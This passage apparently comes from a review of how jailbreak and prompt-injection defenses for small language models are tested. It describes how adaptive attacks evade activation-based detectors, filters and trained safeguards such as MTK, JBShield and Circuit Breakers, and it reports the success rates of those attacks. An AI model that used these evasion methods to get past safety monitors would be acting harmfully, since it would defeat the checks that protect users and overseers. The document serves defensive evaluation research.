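When C is near 0, ω is near 1 and the layer works almost normally. For Llama-3.1-8B, the standard setting was β = 9, so the layer's update is zero when C reaches 1/9 and fully reversed when C is 2/9 or higher. The signal does not identify harmful content as such, so only experiments can show whether this makes the model refuse the right requests.

Dang and colleagues tested TERM on seven families of jailbreaks. They report the share of attacks stopped, and subtracting it from 100% gives the ASR. Averaged over the seven families, the ASR fell from 61.9% to 3.0% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 58.6% to 1.6% on Qwen2.5-7B. The effect was much less consistent on the smaller Qwen3 models:

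| Model | ASR without TERM | ASR with TERM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.4% | 26.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.4% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% | 31.6% |

According to the appendix, the researchers tested each model with the same attack prompts whether it had no defense, TERM or one of seven rival defenses. Most of the prompts come from fixed templates, ciphers or translations and count as static. The GCG and AutoDAN prompts come from optimization but were not regenerated for each defense, so they count as transferred attacks.

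In describing the attacks, Dang and colleagues do not name the model on which the GCG and AutoDAN prompts were optimized. None of the GCG prompts worked on the undefended Qwen3-4B, which would be surprising if they had been optimized on it. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive and multi-turn attacks to future work.

### An attack redesigned for each detector

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed the attack for each defense they tested in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. Their own defense, MTK, detects jailbreaks by reading the model's activations before the model answers. At each layer, it ranks 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt, and records how high the nearest harmless ones rank. A harmless prompt should have harmless neighbors at every layer, while a jailbreak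 tends to start near the harmful prompts and move toward the harmless ones in later layers. A simple anomaly detector, trained only on harmless prompts, flags unusual sequences of ranks.

The researchers gave their attacker full access to the model and the detector. They added a second goal to GCG's search, to avoid being flagged, and wrote a different version of that goal for each of five detectors, so the attack counts as adaptive. They set each detector to flag about 5% of harmless prompts.

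The table compares ordinary GCG prompts with the adapted ones on Llama 2 7B. The last column gives an estimate of how often the adapted attack both jailbreaks the model and escapes detection.

| Detector | Ordinary prompts caught | Adapted prompts caught | Jailbreak succeeds undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 78% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 62% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 50% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 48% |
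| MTK | 95% | 76% | 17% |

HiddenDetect and SaP look useful in the second column but are almost useless in the third. On Vicuna-7B, the adapted attacks evaded all four rival detectors every time, while MTK caught 85% of the attacks adapted to it.

Zhang and colleagues calculate the last column by multiplying the share of prompts that jailbreak the model by the share that escape detection. For MTK on Llama 2, this is 0.72 × 0.24 ≈ 0.17. The product equals the true joint rate only if prompts that jailbreak the model are as likely to be caught as prompts that don't. If the prompts that escape are mainly the ones that jailbreak the model, the joint rate could be as high as 24%, still far below the estimates for the other detectors.

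The test of MTK deserves more weight than those of the other four papers, but it does not rule out a stronger attack. Ranks do not change smoothly with the prompt, so the search had to use a smooth substitute for what MTK measures, and a better substitute might exist. The researchers also had to choose how much weight the search gave to avoiding detection. For the comparison, they used the weight that jailbroke the model most often, but another might have produced more undetected jailbreaks. They were also attacking their own defense, as had most designers of the image defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke.

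### How common each kind of test is

The next table applies the four questions to these papers. Each is from 2025 or 2026 and proposes a defense and tests it on at least one small model. The last column gives the strongest kind of attack used in each paper, as far as the paper's description shows.

| Defense | Researchers | Main attack prompts | Generated again with the defense in place? | Changed to suit the defense? | Strongest kind established |
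|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASE | Shi and colleagues | Four fixed sets, human-written jailbreaks, PAP, PAIR | Not stated for PAIR | No | Transferred |
| LiteLMGuard | Nakka and colleagues | Direct requests, DeepInception, AutoDAN | Not stated for AutoDAN | No | Transferred |
| SAFESHIELD | Zhou and colleagues | Fixed sets, 107 hand-made prompts | No | Not stated for the hand-made prompts | Static |
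| TERM | Dang and colleagues | Fixed templates, GCG, AutoDAN and others | No | No | Transferred |
| MTK | Zhang and colleagues | Ten ordinary attacks, adapted GCG | Yes, for adapted GCG | Yes, for adapted GCG | Adaptive |

The strongest clearly documented attack is adaptive in one of the five papers, transferred in three, and static in one. It is not a generic optimized attack in any of them, but EASE's PAIR test and LiteLMGuard's AutoDAN test may have been of that kind. The sample is small and hand-picked, so these counts don't estimate how common each kind of test is.

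Zhang and colleagues make a somewhat larger comparison, rating 19 earlier detectors on several properties, including defense against adaptive attacks. They mark that property as not applicable for four detectors, which use another language model to screen prompts or answers. Of the other 15, they credit only three (GradCuff, SmoothLLM and JailGuard) with defending against adaptive attacks. A detector that had faced an adaptive attack and failed would presumably get no credit, so the ratings don't show how many had been tested. Zhang and colleagues were also presenting a competing detector.

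Both counts are consistent with Nasr and colleagues' low opinion of current testing. Xu and colleagues complain that evaluations rely too heavily on ASR and neglect matters such as whether results are stable from run to run. This is separate from the choice of attack, since a paper could report many other measures but use only old prompts, or report only ASR but obtain it with a strong adaptive attack.

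### What fixed prompts are good for

Fixed prompts let testers compare two systems on the same inputs. If an attack optimizes prompts separately for each system, a difference in results may only mean that one search went better than the other.

Zhou and colleagues used this advantage to test whether SAFESHIELD's input check needs to be able to stop a request. They ran the same 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts through two versions of the system. In the first, a rejection ended processing. In the second, the system recorded the rejection but continued. The first version stopped 81.5% of harmful requests and the second stopped 54.0%. Because both versions received the same prompts, the researchers could also compare their decisions one by one. Only the first version was right on 62 prompts, and only the second was right on 8, a split that would almost never arise by chance (p = 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹).

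The same kind of comparison can reveal new failures that an average hides. Dang and colleagues tracked 650 attack prompts on Qwen3-14B and found that TERM blocked 15.85% of them that had previously succeeded, but let through 8.62% that the undefended model had resisted. The average would show only an improvement of about 7 percentage points. New failures also appeared on all four smaller Qwen3 models in this analysis, which ranged from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Developers can catch such regressions early by rerunning a fixed set of prompts after every update.

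Fixed sets are also easy to share and take little compute to run. A tester sends each prompt once, whereas an optimized attack may need many model calls for a single behavior. Xu and colleagues note that the computing and API costs of the more advanced attacks limit how far other researchers can scale and reproduce them. Anyone with the same prompts, model and settings can repeat a static test, while the result of an adaptive attack depends partly on the skill of the person who designed it.

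A static test is also realistic for an attacker who copies a jailbreak from a forum and gives up if it fails. A collection of prompts gathered from online platforms, such as DAN, measures that threat fairly directly as long as it is up to date. If a service mostly faces such users, lowering the success rate of public prompts is a real benefit.

None of this shows that a defense can withstand an attacker who studies it. A static test may not even show which of two defenses would do better against such an attacker. In the MTK study on Llama 2, the ranking of the four rival detectors reversed when the attack was adapted to each one. HiddenDetect caught the most ordinary GCG prompts, followed by SaP, GradSafe and HSF. Against the adapted attacks, HSF let the fewest jailbreaks through undetected, followed by GradSafe, SaP and HiddenDetect. The gap between HSF and GradSafe was only two percentage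 points, and the comparison covers only one model and one attack method.

A public set also becomes less useful as developers train on it. EASE trained its models on WildJailbreak data before running the WildJailbreak test, and a later model's initial training data may include all of the public sets. A low ASR may then mean that the model recognizes prompts from its training. Developers can slow this loss by keeping some prompts private, but then other researchers can't reproduce the result.

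Fixed prompts are therefore most useful at the start of an evaluation. If a defense fails on them, its developers can fix it before running an adaptive attack, which takes more work. If it passes, they can report the share of those prompts it blocked on that model, but they still need an adaptive test before saying that it resists jailbreaks.

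## Checking whether the test attacks could have succeeded

An attack success rate of 0% can mean that a defense stopped every attack, or that the attacks would have failed even without it. Readers can often tell which by comparing a paper's main results with its appendix. GUARD-SLM, a March 2026 detector for small models, is a good example because its scores are nearly perfect and its paper includes most of the numbers needed to check them.

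### How GUARD-SLM works

Mia, Molto and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD-SLM*, train a classifier to recognize jailbreaks from the model's activations, as the earlier detector JBShield also does. GUARD-SLM handles each prompt in five steps:

1. The model processes the whole prompt once, without writing anything. This forward pass produces a list of activations for every token at every layer.
2. The detector takes the last token's activations, h, at one chosen layer, such as layer 13 of the 32 in Llama-2-7B. The last token can draw on all the earlier ones, so h carries information about the whole prompt.
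3. It standardizes each number in h by computing (h − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are that number's mean and standard deviation over the training prompts. This stops a few large activations from dominating the rest.
4. A support vector machine, which is a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of examples, decides which side of the boundary the result falls on.
5. If it falls on the jailbreak side, the system refuses. Otherwise the model writes its answer, reusing the computation from the first step.

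The support vector machine compares two standardized lists u and v with the formula

K(u, v) = exp(−γ‖u − v‖²)

K is 1 when the lists are identical and falls toward 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by γ. The classifier bases its verdict on the new prompt's similarities to selected training prompts. It weights each similarity by a learned amount, then adds those for harmful prompts and subtracts those for harmless ones.

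Mia and colleagues tested GUARD-SLM on Llama-2-7B with nine jailbreak methods and harmful requests from HarmBench. The ASR was 0.00% for eight methods and 0.74% for the ninth, a varied set of prompts called Jailbroken. At layer 13, the detector caught 99.26% of the Jailbroken prompts, so the 0.74% appears to be the share it missed. If so, the true ASR is probably lower, since the undefended model resists most of those prompts.

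### Did the attacks work without the defense?

The main table compares GUARD-SLM with seven other defenses but has no row for the undefended model. Those baselines are in the appendix:

| Attack on Llama-2-7B | ASR without a defense | ASR with GUARD-SLM |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 100.00% | 0.00% |
| Cipher | 78.25% | 0.00% |
| CodeChameleon | 61.00% | 0.00% |
| TAP | 58.50% | 0.00% |
| DeepInception | 46.50% | 0.00% |
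| Jailbroken | 21.62% | 0.74% |
| PAIR | 18.00% | 0.00% |
| ICA | 1.00% | 0.00% |
| GCG | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The AutoDAN row is informative because every prompt worked without the detector and failed with it. The GCG row provides no evidence about protection, and the ICA row provides very little. The other six rows show real reductions.

GPT-4o-mini judged the undefended answers and GPT-4o judged the defended ones, so the two columns are not perfectly comparable. With SmoothLLM, GCG succeeded 4% of the time and PAIR 24.5%, both more often than with no defense. SmoothLLM might make the model less safe, but the change of judge or ordinary variation between runs could also explain the increases, so differences of a few percentage points in this comparison mean little.

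GCG also did badly on six of the seven undefended small models in the paper's first table, which uses requests from AdvBench. Its success rate was 0.00% on Vicuna, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma, 0.19% on Llama-2 (one request in 520), 0.96% on OpenChat and 42.69% on Yi-6B. AutoDAN's success rate was 98% to 100% on all seven.

Other researchers have had far more success with GCG on the same models. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which introduced the method, optimized a separate prompt for each of 100 requests and reported an ASR of 99% on Vicuna-7B and 56% on Llama-2-7B. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) measured 91% on the version of Vicuna that Mia and colleagues used. *AISafetyLab* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) measured 82% on that version with 50 HarmBench requests.

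GCG's measured success rate depends on the judge, but the choice of judge alone is unlikely to explain a rate of zero. In *TeleAI-Safety* (2025), GCG's success rate on Vicuna-7B was 91% with one judge and 10% with another.

More likely, the prompts were poorly suited to most of these models. Mia and colleagues collected their optimized prompts from a public GitHub repository, but they do not name it or report which models the prompts were optimized on. They interpret their results to mean that some jailbreak methods do not generalize to small models. The published results for GCG contradict this, at least for Vicuna and Llama-2.

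One way to avoid the problem is to count only prompts that worked without the defense. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) describes a test on Llama-2 in which only 301 of 5,720 attack prompts succeeded without a defense. If the researchers had counted all 5,720, Llama-2 would have scored 94.7% with no defense. They counted only the 301, of which MTK, the strongest detector in the earlier adaptive test, blocked 41.0%.

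Testers can also choose a more vulnerable model. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) compared defenses on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 because attacks often succeed on them, which makes differences between defenses easier to see. In its pilot runs, the most advanced commercial models resisted nearly every attack.

Even with attacks that work, it is harder to tell a strong defense from a weaker one on Llama-2. ICD, a defense that adds examples of refusals to the prompt, did almost as well on that model as GUARD-SLM. It cut the success rate of six of the nine attacks to 0% and left none above 5%. When Zhang, Lei and colleagues tested ICD on Vicuna, AutoDAN still succeeded 90% of the time and Jailbroken 72%. The judges and prompts differed, but the gap is large enough that a near-perfect score on Llama-2 should not be assumed to hold for other small models. There is some direct evidence that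 GUARD-SLM's does, since its detection rates on the nine attacks were also close to 100% on Vicuna and Mistral.

### How well optimized prompts transfer

A prompt optimized on one model may work well on a second and fail completely on a third. Eddoubi and colleagues optimized GCG prompts on five models, using 100 AdvBench requests, and sent each set to all five. These are the success rates with the prompts left exactly as optimized:

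| Optimized on | DeepSeek-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 11% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 45% | 34% | 0% | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 11% | 1% | 94% | 0% | 19% |
| Llama-2-7B | 20% | 4% | 44% | 40% | 24% |
| Vicuna-7B | 10% | 1% | 34% | 0% | 91% |

GCG prompts optimized on other models never worked on Llama-2, but those optimized on Llama-2 itself worked 40% of the time. A tester who used only transferred prompts would wrongly conclude that Llama-2 was immune to GCG. Transferred prompts are not always weaker, though. On DeepSeek, prompts optimized on Qwen and Llama-2 worked more often than those optimized on DeepSeek itself.

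The table also makes GUARD-SLM's baselines look stranger. Transfer could explain the near-zero rate on Llama-2, but Mia and colleagues got 0% on both Vicuna and Mistral, where transferred prompts succeeded 15% to 25% and 33% to 44% of the time. Even plain requests might have done better, since 58 of the 100 that Luo and Han sent to Vicuna five times each got at least one harmful answer. Something besides transfer probably went wrong, such as a formatting error, but the GUARD-SLM paper does not give enough detail to identify it.

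Small changes can also raise a transfer rate a lot. When Eddoubi and colleagues tried two versions of each prompt and counted a success if either worked, the transfer rate for prompts from Llama-2 on Vicuna rose from 24% to 73%. A transfer may therefore fail mainly because the tester tried too few variations, rather than because the target is resistant.

Related models tend to share weaknesses. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes prompts optimized on Qwen3-4B to make AI agents follow planted instructions. The prompts succeeded roughly 25% to 36% of the time within the Qwen family and less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks can also transfer better in one direction than the other. According to *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), prompts optimized on Llama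 3.2 transferred better to Qwen, which had weaker safety training, than prompts optimized on Qwen did to Llama.

A transferred attack should also be compared with direct requests, as Luo and Han's results show. With 15 attempts per behavior for both methods, GCG prompts succeeded on 15% of behaviors on GPT-4o, compared with 7% for direct requests. On Claude Sonnet 4, GCG prompts succeeded on 2% and direct requests on 5%, so anyone testing a defense on that model with those prompts would be using an attack that did no better than direct requests.

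Defenses that retrain the model are also difficult to test. *Snare* (2026) describes a defense applied with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. Prompts optimized on the original models worked well on those models, but their success rate dropped to 0% on the fine-tuned versions. This test passes the baseline check because the prompts worked before the fine-tuning. But the fine-tuning may have stopped those particular prompts from working without making the model any harder to attack with new ones. A tester could check by fine-tuning a second copy of the original model on harmless data and sending it the same prompts. If they fail on that copy too, the drop isn't evidence that the defense made the model safer.

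### Had the detector seen these attacks before?

GUARD-SLM judges a prompt by its resemblance to training prompts, so its score depends on how closely the test prompts resembled the training prompts. Mia and colleagues list a collection of 94,320 prompts, with 52,000 harmless prompts, 32,490 direct harmful requests and 9,830 jailbreaks. The jailbreaks come from the same nine families as those in the test.

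The researchers label this collection as data for analyzing activations and do not say which parts they used to train the classifier. The classifier was probably trained on all nine families, because training requires jailbreak examples and they describe no other source of them. They have published their training and test data, so anyone can check this.

If the families do overlap, GUARD-SLM was tested on new requests inside familiar kinds of jailbreak. The training requests came mainly from AdvBench and JailBreakV-28K, while the test requests came from HarmBench. Mia and colleagues describe the result as robustness to unseen jailbreak prompts, which is fair with respect to the requests. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) reports the same kind of test for the FrameShield detector, which usually did about as well on new harmful goals as on familiar ones. Neither test measured how the detector would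 handle a new kind of jailbreak. EASE's WildJailbreak score had a similar weakness because its training and test prompts came from the same dataset.

A stronger test is to train the detector without one attack family and then test it on that family alone. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) does this for each of five jailbreak types. Some detectors do well on this kind of test. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), AdvGuard, which detects attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions, caught between 99.9% and 100% of attacks from each of four families left out of its training, with no false alarms.

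Detectors built like GUARD-SLM can also do very badly on datasets they weren't trained on. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained support vector machines on the last token's activations and got over 98% accuracy on new examples from the training datasets. But on Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier trained on one set of harmful questions recognized only 29.0% of the harmful requests from HarmBench and 41.7% of those from AdvBench. With a different training set, the figures were 7.5% and 15.2%.

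GUARD-SLM did much better on direct requests. At layer 13, it caught 96.5% of those in HarmBench on Llama-2 and 87.5% on Vicuna. It may have done better because its training set was much larger and more varied.

The choice of layer is a minor source of overlap. Mia and colleagues selected the layer that classified best, layer 13, which has the highest detection rate of Llama-2's 32 layers on the Jailbroken test. If they chose it using the test results, the score is inflated, but only slightly, since layers 12 and 14 caught 99.00% and 99.24% of the same prompts.

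### Does it detect harm or the template?

GUARD-SLM's first-layer results suggest that it may detect the form of an attack more than the harm in it. At that layer, the classifier for Llama-2 caught only 53% of HarmBench's plain requests, but 100% of the prompts in eight attack families and 86% of the Jailbroken prompts. Plain requests should be easy for a harm detector to catch, since nothing disguises them.

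The first layer has done little processing, so the classifier was probably responding to surface features such as length, layout or characteristic wording. Mia and colleagues take the high scores as evidence that jailbreaks are visible at every layer. That may well be true, but a jailbreak can be visible just because it looks odd. By layer 13, the classifier also recognized most plain requests, so it was using more than the attack format. Its scores on eight jailbreak families were already about 100% at the first layer, so we can't tell from them how much of that extra information it used on jailbreaks.

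GUARD-SLM's harmless test prompts were 200 ordinary instructions from the Dolly dataset, with no templates, so they could not show whether the detector was responding to harm or to the template. Testing harmless requests inside the same templates as the attacks would help to settle this, as it would for LiteLMGuard's perfect score on DeepInception.

Wang, Wei and colleagues ran a similar control on plain requests. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Their classifiers correctly accepted only 8% to 37% of these rewrites. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions to remove the original sentence pattern, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The classifiers had mostly learned how harmful requests in these datasets tend to be phrased.

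When asked directly whether a request was harmful, the models classified at least 96.5% of the prompts in each dataset correctly, so the classifiers had missed a distinction that the models could make.

WildJailbreak can serve as a control because it contains both harmful requests (2,000) and harmless ones (210) written in the style of jailbreaks. In *CT0* (2026), a model trained for cybersecurity flagged 96.6% of the harmful requests and 14.3% of the harmless ones. The model was clearly responding to more than style, but it would still block about one in seven harmless requests written this way.

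Tests need a separate control for alarming vocabulary, because a detector may flag a harmless question over a single word. Zhang and colleagues, who designed MTK, give the example of a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. Wang, Wei and colleagues found that their classifiers wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words.

A detector that recognizes only templates will block harmless prompts that resemble them, and an attacker may get past it with a new format.

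### How much can zero successes prove?

Even if every test prompt is effective and new to the detector, a score of zero leaves some uncertainty. As with repeated tries, if an attack really succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make this result happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

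For n = 50, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%. For n = 200, it is 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or about 1.5%. Dividing 3 by n gives almost the same answers. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 prompts with no successes.

Most of GUARD-SLM's results move in steps of 0.5 percentage points, which implies 200 prompts per attack. The 0% scores are therefore compatible with a miss rate of up to 1.5% on similar prompts. If we count only prompts that worked on the undefended model, some of the bounds are much weaker:

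| Attack on Llama-2-7B | Prompts that worked without the defense | Still worked with it | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 200 | 0 | 1.5% |
| TAP | 117 | 0 | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 36 | 0 | 8% |
| ICA | 2 | 0 | 78% |
| GCG | 0 | 0 | None |

Even these bounds are somewhat optimistic. Prompts from the same attack method often share most of their text, so 200 of them provide less information than 200 independent tests would.

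The bounds also apply only to more prompts of the same kind. In the AISafetyLab tests, a small guard model called Prompt Guard stopped all 13 attacks on 50 requests. Without it, each attack had worked at least 24% of the time. Luo and Han later tested its successor, Prompt Guard 2, against five attacks with 5 to 80 attempts per behavior, and it cut their success rates by only 54% on average. No calculation from the earlier 50 requests could have predicted this result, although it doesn't directly refute the earlier one because the guards are different versions.

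An attacker who can study GUARD-SLM could also search for a prompt that jailbreaks the model but produces activations similar to those of a harmless prompt. Mia and colleagues did not run such an attack, and they leave testing against unseen and adaptive attacks to future work.

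## What happened when defenses were attacked anew

Researchers have run adaptive attacks on several published defenses, and the defenses have usually done badly. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve in October 2025. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) and *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) each attacked a single defense for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-tested seven prompt-injection defenses on two small models before proposing a new one.

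The table lists the main results. The researchers who re-tested the defenses measured the earlier figures marked "static" themselves, using fixed attacks. The other earlier figures come from each defense's designers.

| Defense | Threat | Model | What the attacker could use | Earlier ASR | New ASR | Re-tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPO (safety prompt) | Jailbreak | Not named | Gradients, or token probabilities | Near 0% for most of the 12 | 96%, 98% | Nasr and colleagues |
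| Circuit Breakers (extra training) | Jailbreak | Not named | Token probabilities | Near 0% for most of the 12 | 100% | Nasr and colleagues |
| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreak | Llama-3-8B | Embeddings | 9.6% | 100% | Schwinn and Geisler |
| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreak | Mistral-7B | Embeddings | 15.7% | 100% | Schwinn and Geisler |
| JBShield, detector only | Jailbreak | Llama-3-8B | Weights and detector | 0% | 46.2% on average, 53.4% at most | Derya and Sunar |
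| JBShield, full system | Jailbreak | Llama-3-8B | Weights and detector | 0% | Up to 30.7% | Derya and Sunar |
| MetaSecAlign (extra training) | Injection | 70 billion parameters | Outputs | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| MELON (hidden second run) | Injection | Llama-3.3-70B | Outputs | 23% (static) | 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard (input filter) | Injection | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Outputs and the filter's score | 0% (static) | 71% | Nasr and colleagues |
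| PIGuard | Injection | Qwen3-4B | Outputs | 3.3% (static average) | 50% (worst of six attacks) | He and colleagues |

### Twelve defenses, two of them against jailbreaks

Nasr and colleagues reached success rates of about 90% or more against ten of the twelve defenses, although most of the designers had reported rates near 0%. Only RPO and Circuit Breakers aim to stop jailbreaks, so only those two results are evidence about jailbreak defenses. The other ten tests concerned prompt injection.

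The researchers also warn against comparing the figures across defenses. Where they could, they tested each defense the way its original paper did, and they chose the attack they expected to work best against it. A gap between 71% and 96% may therefore come from differences in the tests rather than in the defenses.

RPO adds a passage of text to the prompt. Its designers used a gradient search to find wording that kept a model refusing a collection of known and automatically generated attacks, and they assumed this wording would also stop other attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested that assumption on HarmBench requests. GCG, run with gradients against the defended model, succeeded 96% of the time. An attacking language model, which improved through reinforcement learning over 32 sessions of five tries per request, succeeded 98% of the time.

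The 96% may be the more damaging result because it came from GCG, a generic optimized attack. The researchers ran GCG much as its inventors had published it, but with the defense in place, whereas the attacking language model had received a description of RPO. RPO also makes a model less useful to ordinary users. When Xu and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, the share of harmless prompts that the model refused rose from 8.0% to 57.2%.

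Four of the twelve defenses are filters that screen incoming text for planted instructions. Three are small classifiers, such as the 86-million-parameter Prompt Guard 2, and the fourth is Google's proprietary Model Armor. Such a filter works only if planted instructions look different from ordinary text. Nasr and colleagues had a language model rewrite the planted text repeatedly, using the filter's verdict and confidence score as feedback. Many successful versions read like routine office notes, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many real notes.

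With Gemini 2.5 Pro behind the filter, these attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of the filters and 71% of the time against PIGuard. But PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the system completed from 74% to 39%. The researchers doubt that it would still outperform the other filters if it were tuned to raise fewer false alarms. They still consider filters useful against unskilled attackers.

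Guard models have also done badly against tailored jailbreaks. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) used a 9-billion-parameter guard to screen the inputs and outputs of Qwen3-14B. On a set of especially dangerous requests, ordinary attacks never succeeded. An attack designed for the whole pipeline succeeded 71% of the time, and one prepared without access to the pipeline succeeded 33%.

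The MELON test is one of the few that measure how much knowing the defense helps an attacker. MELON runs the model twice on the same incoming text, once with the user's request and once with a harmless dummy task. If the model takes the same action both times, the instruction for that action probably came from the text. This check depends on the attacker not planning for the second run. On Llama-3.3-70B, the attack search succeeded 76% of the time when it had no information about MELON and 95% of the time when the attacking model knew how MELON worked.

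Nasr and colleagues also held a contest, limited to prompt injection, with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Both people and the automated search attempted 29 of the same scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them, with up to 800 queries per scenario. This comparison favors the people, because hundreds of them could attempt a scenario that the search attempted once. Among individuals who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and two others did worse than the search.

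The contestants did not know whether a defense was in place, so their success rates may underestimate what informed attackers could do. The contest is also a poor way to rank defenses. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded when Prompt Guard was active and 9.3% when it was not, probably because the people who attempted the two versions differed in skill or effort, not because the filter helped the attackers.

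### Circuit Breakers and attacks on embeddings

Circuit Breakers retrains a model so that harmful requests disrupt its internal processing. Training turns the activations for harmful examples away from their directions in the original model, while keeping those for ordinary examples close to where they were. An attacker who gets past the model's refusal should then receive nothing useful. This works only if a new jailbreak produces activations similar enough to those of the harmful training examples.

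*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced circuit breakers on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The evaluation included old prompts and white-box attacks, one of which operated on the model's embeddings.

An embedding is the list of numbers a model first converts a token into. Llama-3-8B has about 128,000 tokens, each with a fixed embedding of 4,096 numbers. A typed prompt can only use those embeddings, but someone who runs the model on their own machine can put any 4,096 numbers in each position.

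That freedom makes the attacker's search much easier. With typed prompts, the attacker has to replace one token with another, and the gradient is only a rough guide to which replacement will help. With embeddings, the attacker can repeatedly change every number slightly in the direction the gradient indicates. The result usually corresponds to no text at all, so the attacker can't send it to a hosted chatbot or hide it in a web page. Schwinn and Geisler therefore call embedding attacks unrealistically strong for testing proprietary models and consider them relevant mostly to open ones.

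The Circuit Breakers paper reported an ASR of 9.6% for this kind of attack on Llama-3-8B and 15.7% on Mistral-7B. Schwinn and Geisler found that the original search was very sensitive to its step size. Changing how the search updated the embeddings and where it started raised the ASR to 51.7% and 57.2%. They then collected 20 answers per request during the search and counted a success if any was harmful, which raised both figures to 100%.

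Part of that last rise comes from giving the attacker more chances. The count is still fair for someone running the model locally, because they can generate as many answers as they like. The judge's errors don't explain the result. The researchers manually checked 20 answers scored as harmful and found one scoring mistake, but other answers to the same request were harmful.

The same attack also had a 100% success rate on three models without circuit breakers, so it can't show whether the defense makes a model any harder to attack. It does show that the original test was too weak. Earlier work in other fields had found that an attacker with unlimited control over a model's continuous inputs should nearly always succeed, so the original result of 9.6% should have raised doubts about the attack that produced it.

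A device owner with this much access could also fine-tune the safeguards away. For a hosted model, the more relevant result is the 100% attack success rate that Nasr and colleagues achieved on HarmBench with ordinary text. Their attack used token probabilities, which anyone can compute on a copy of an open-weight model. They attribute the failure to training on a fixed set of attacks. In image classification, too, training gave lasting protection only when it generated new attacks throughout.

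### How JBShield failed

JBShield looks for two signals in the activations of a prompt's last token. The toxic signal separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the jailbreak signal separates disguised harmful requests from plain ones. To set these up, the defender runs a few dozen example prompts of each kind and finds the direction in which their activations differ most consistently. For a new prompt p, JBShield computes

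toxic score = cos(h(p) − average h of harmless prompts, toxic direction)

jailbreak score = cos(h′(p) − average h′ of harmful prompts, jailbreak direction)

Here h and h′ are the activations at two chosen layers, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. The detector flags a prompt only if both scores reach their thresholds. The full system then strengthens the toxic signal in the activations and weakens the jailbreak signal, so that the model treats the request as harmful and refuses.

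The JBShield paper reports an ASR of 0% on Llama-3-8B for an adaptive attack, a version of GCG altered to act on both signals. Derya and Sunar had no code for that attack and few details of it, so they built their own. Their attacker knew the model's weights and everything about the detector, and could take up to 600 optimization steps for each of 100 requests.

JBShield caught nearly all the prompts that Derya and Sunar tuned only against the model's refusals, and at most 6.1% succeeded. When they tuned prompts against both the refusals and the detector, an average of 46.2% got past the detector and drew a harmful answer, with a range of 40.6% to 53.4% across five settings. Against the full system, the range was 23.5% to 30.7%.

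These percentages exclude requests for which the search found no candidate prompt. In the strongest setting, it found candidates for 88 of the 100 requests, so 53.4% means 47 successes. Counting all the requests in the five settings lowers the detector's ASR from 46.2% to about 43%. A simpler attack, tuned only against the toxic score, also succeeded on 47 of 100 requests.

The defense's weak point was its rule that both scores must exceed their thresholds before a prompt is flagged. In the combined attack, the jailbreak score stayed above its threshold for every candidate, but the toxic score fell below its own in almost every case, so the defense let those prompts through. Using the jailbreak score alone would have caught them all, but an attacker who knew of the change would then have targeted that score.

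Recalibrating JBShield with 10 to 50 examples of each kind did not fix the problem. ASR ranged from 43.6% to 64.1% against the detector and from 26.4% to 38.0% against the full system. The top of the detector's range is higher than the 53.4% usually quoted as the study's headline figure.

JBShield also made Llama-3.1-8B refuse 87.6% of harmless prompts in tests by Xu and colleagues, compared with 8.0% for the undefended model. Different calibration might lower that rate, but few people would use a model that refused so much. GUARD-SLM is a defense of the same type, and its near-perfect scores come from weaker tests than the one JBShield had already passed.

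### RTV, the proposed replacement

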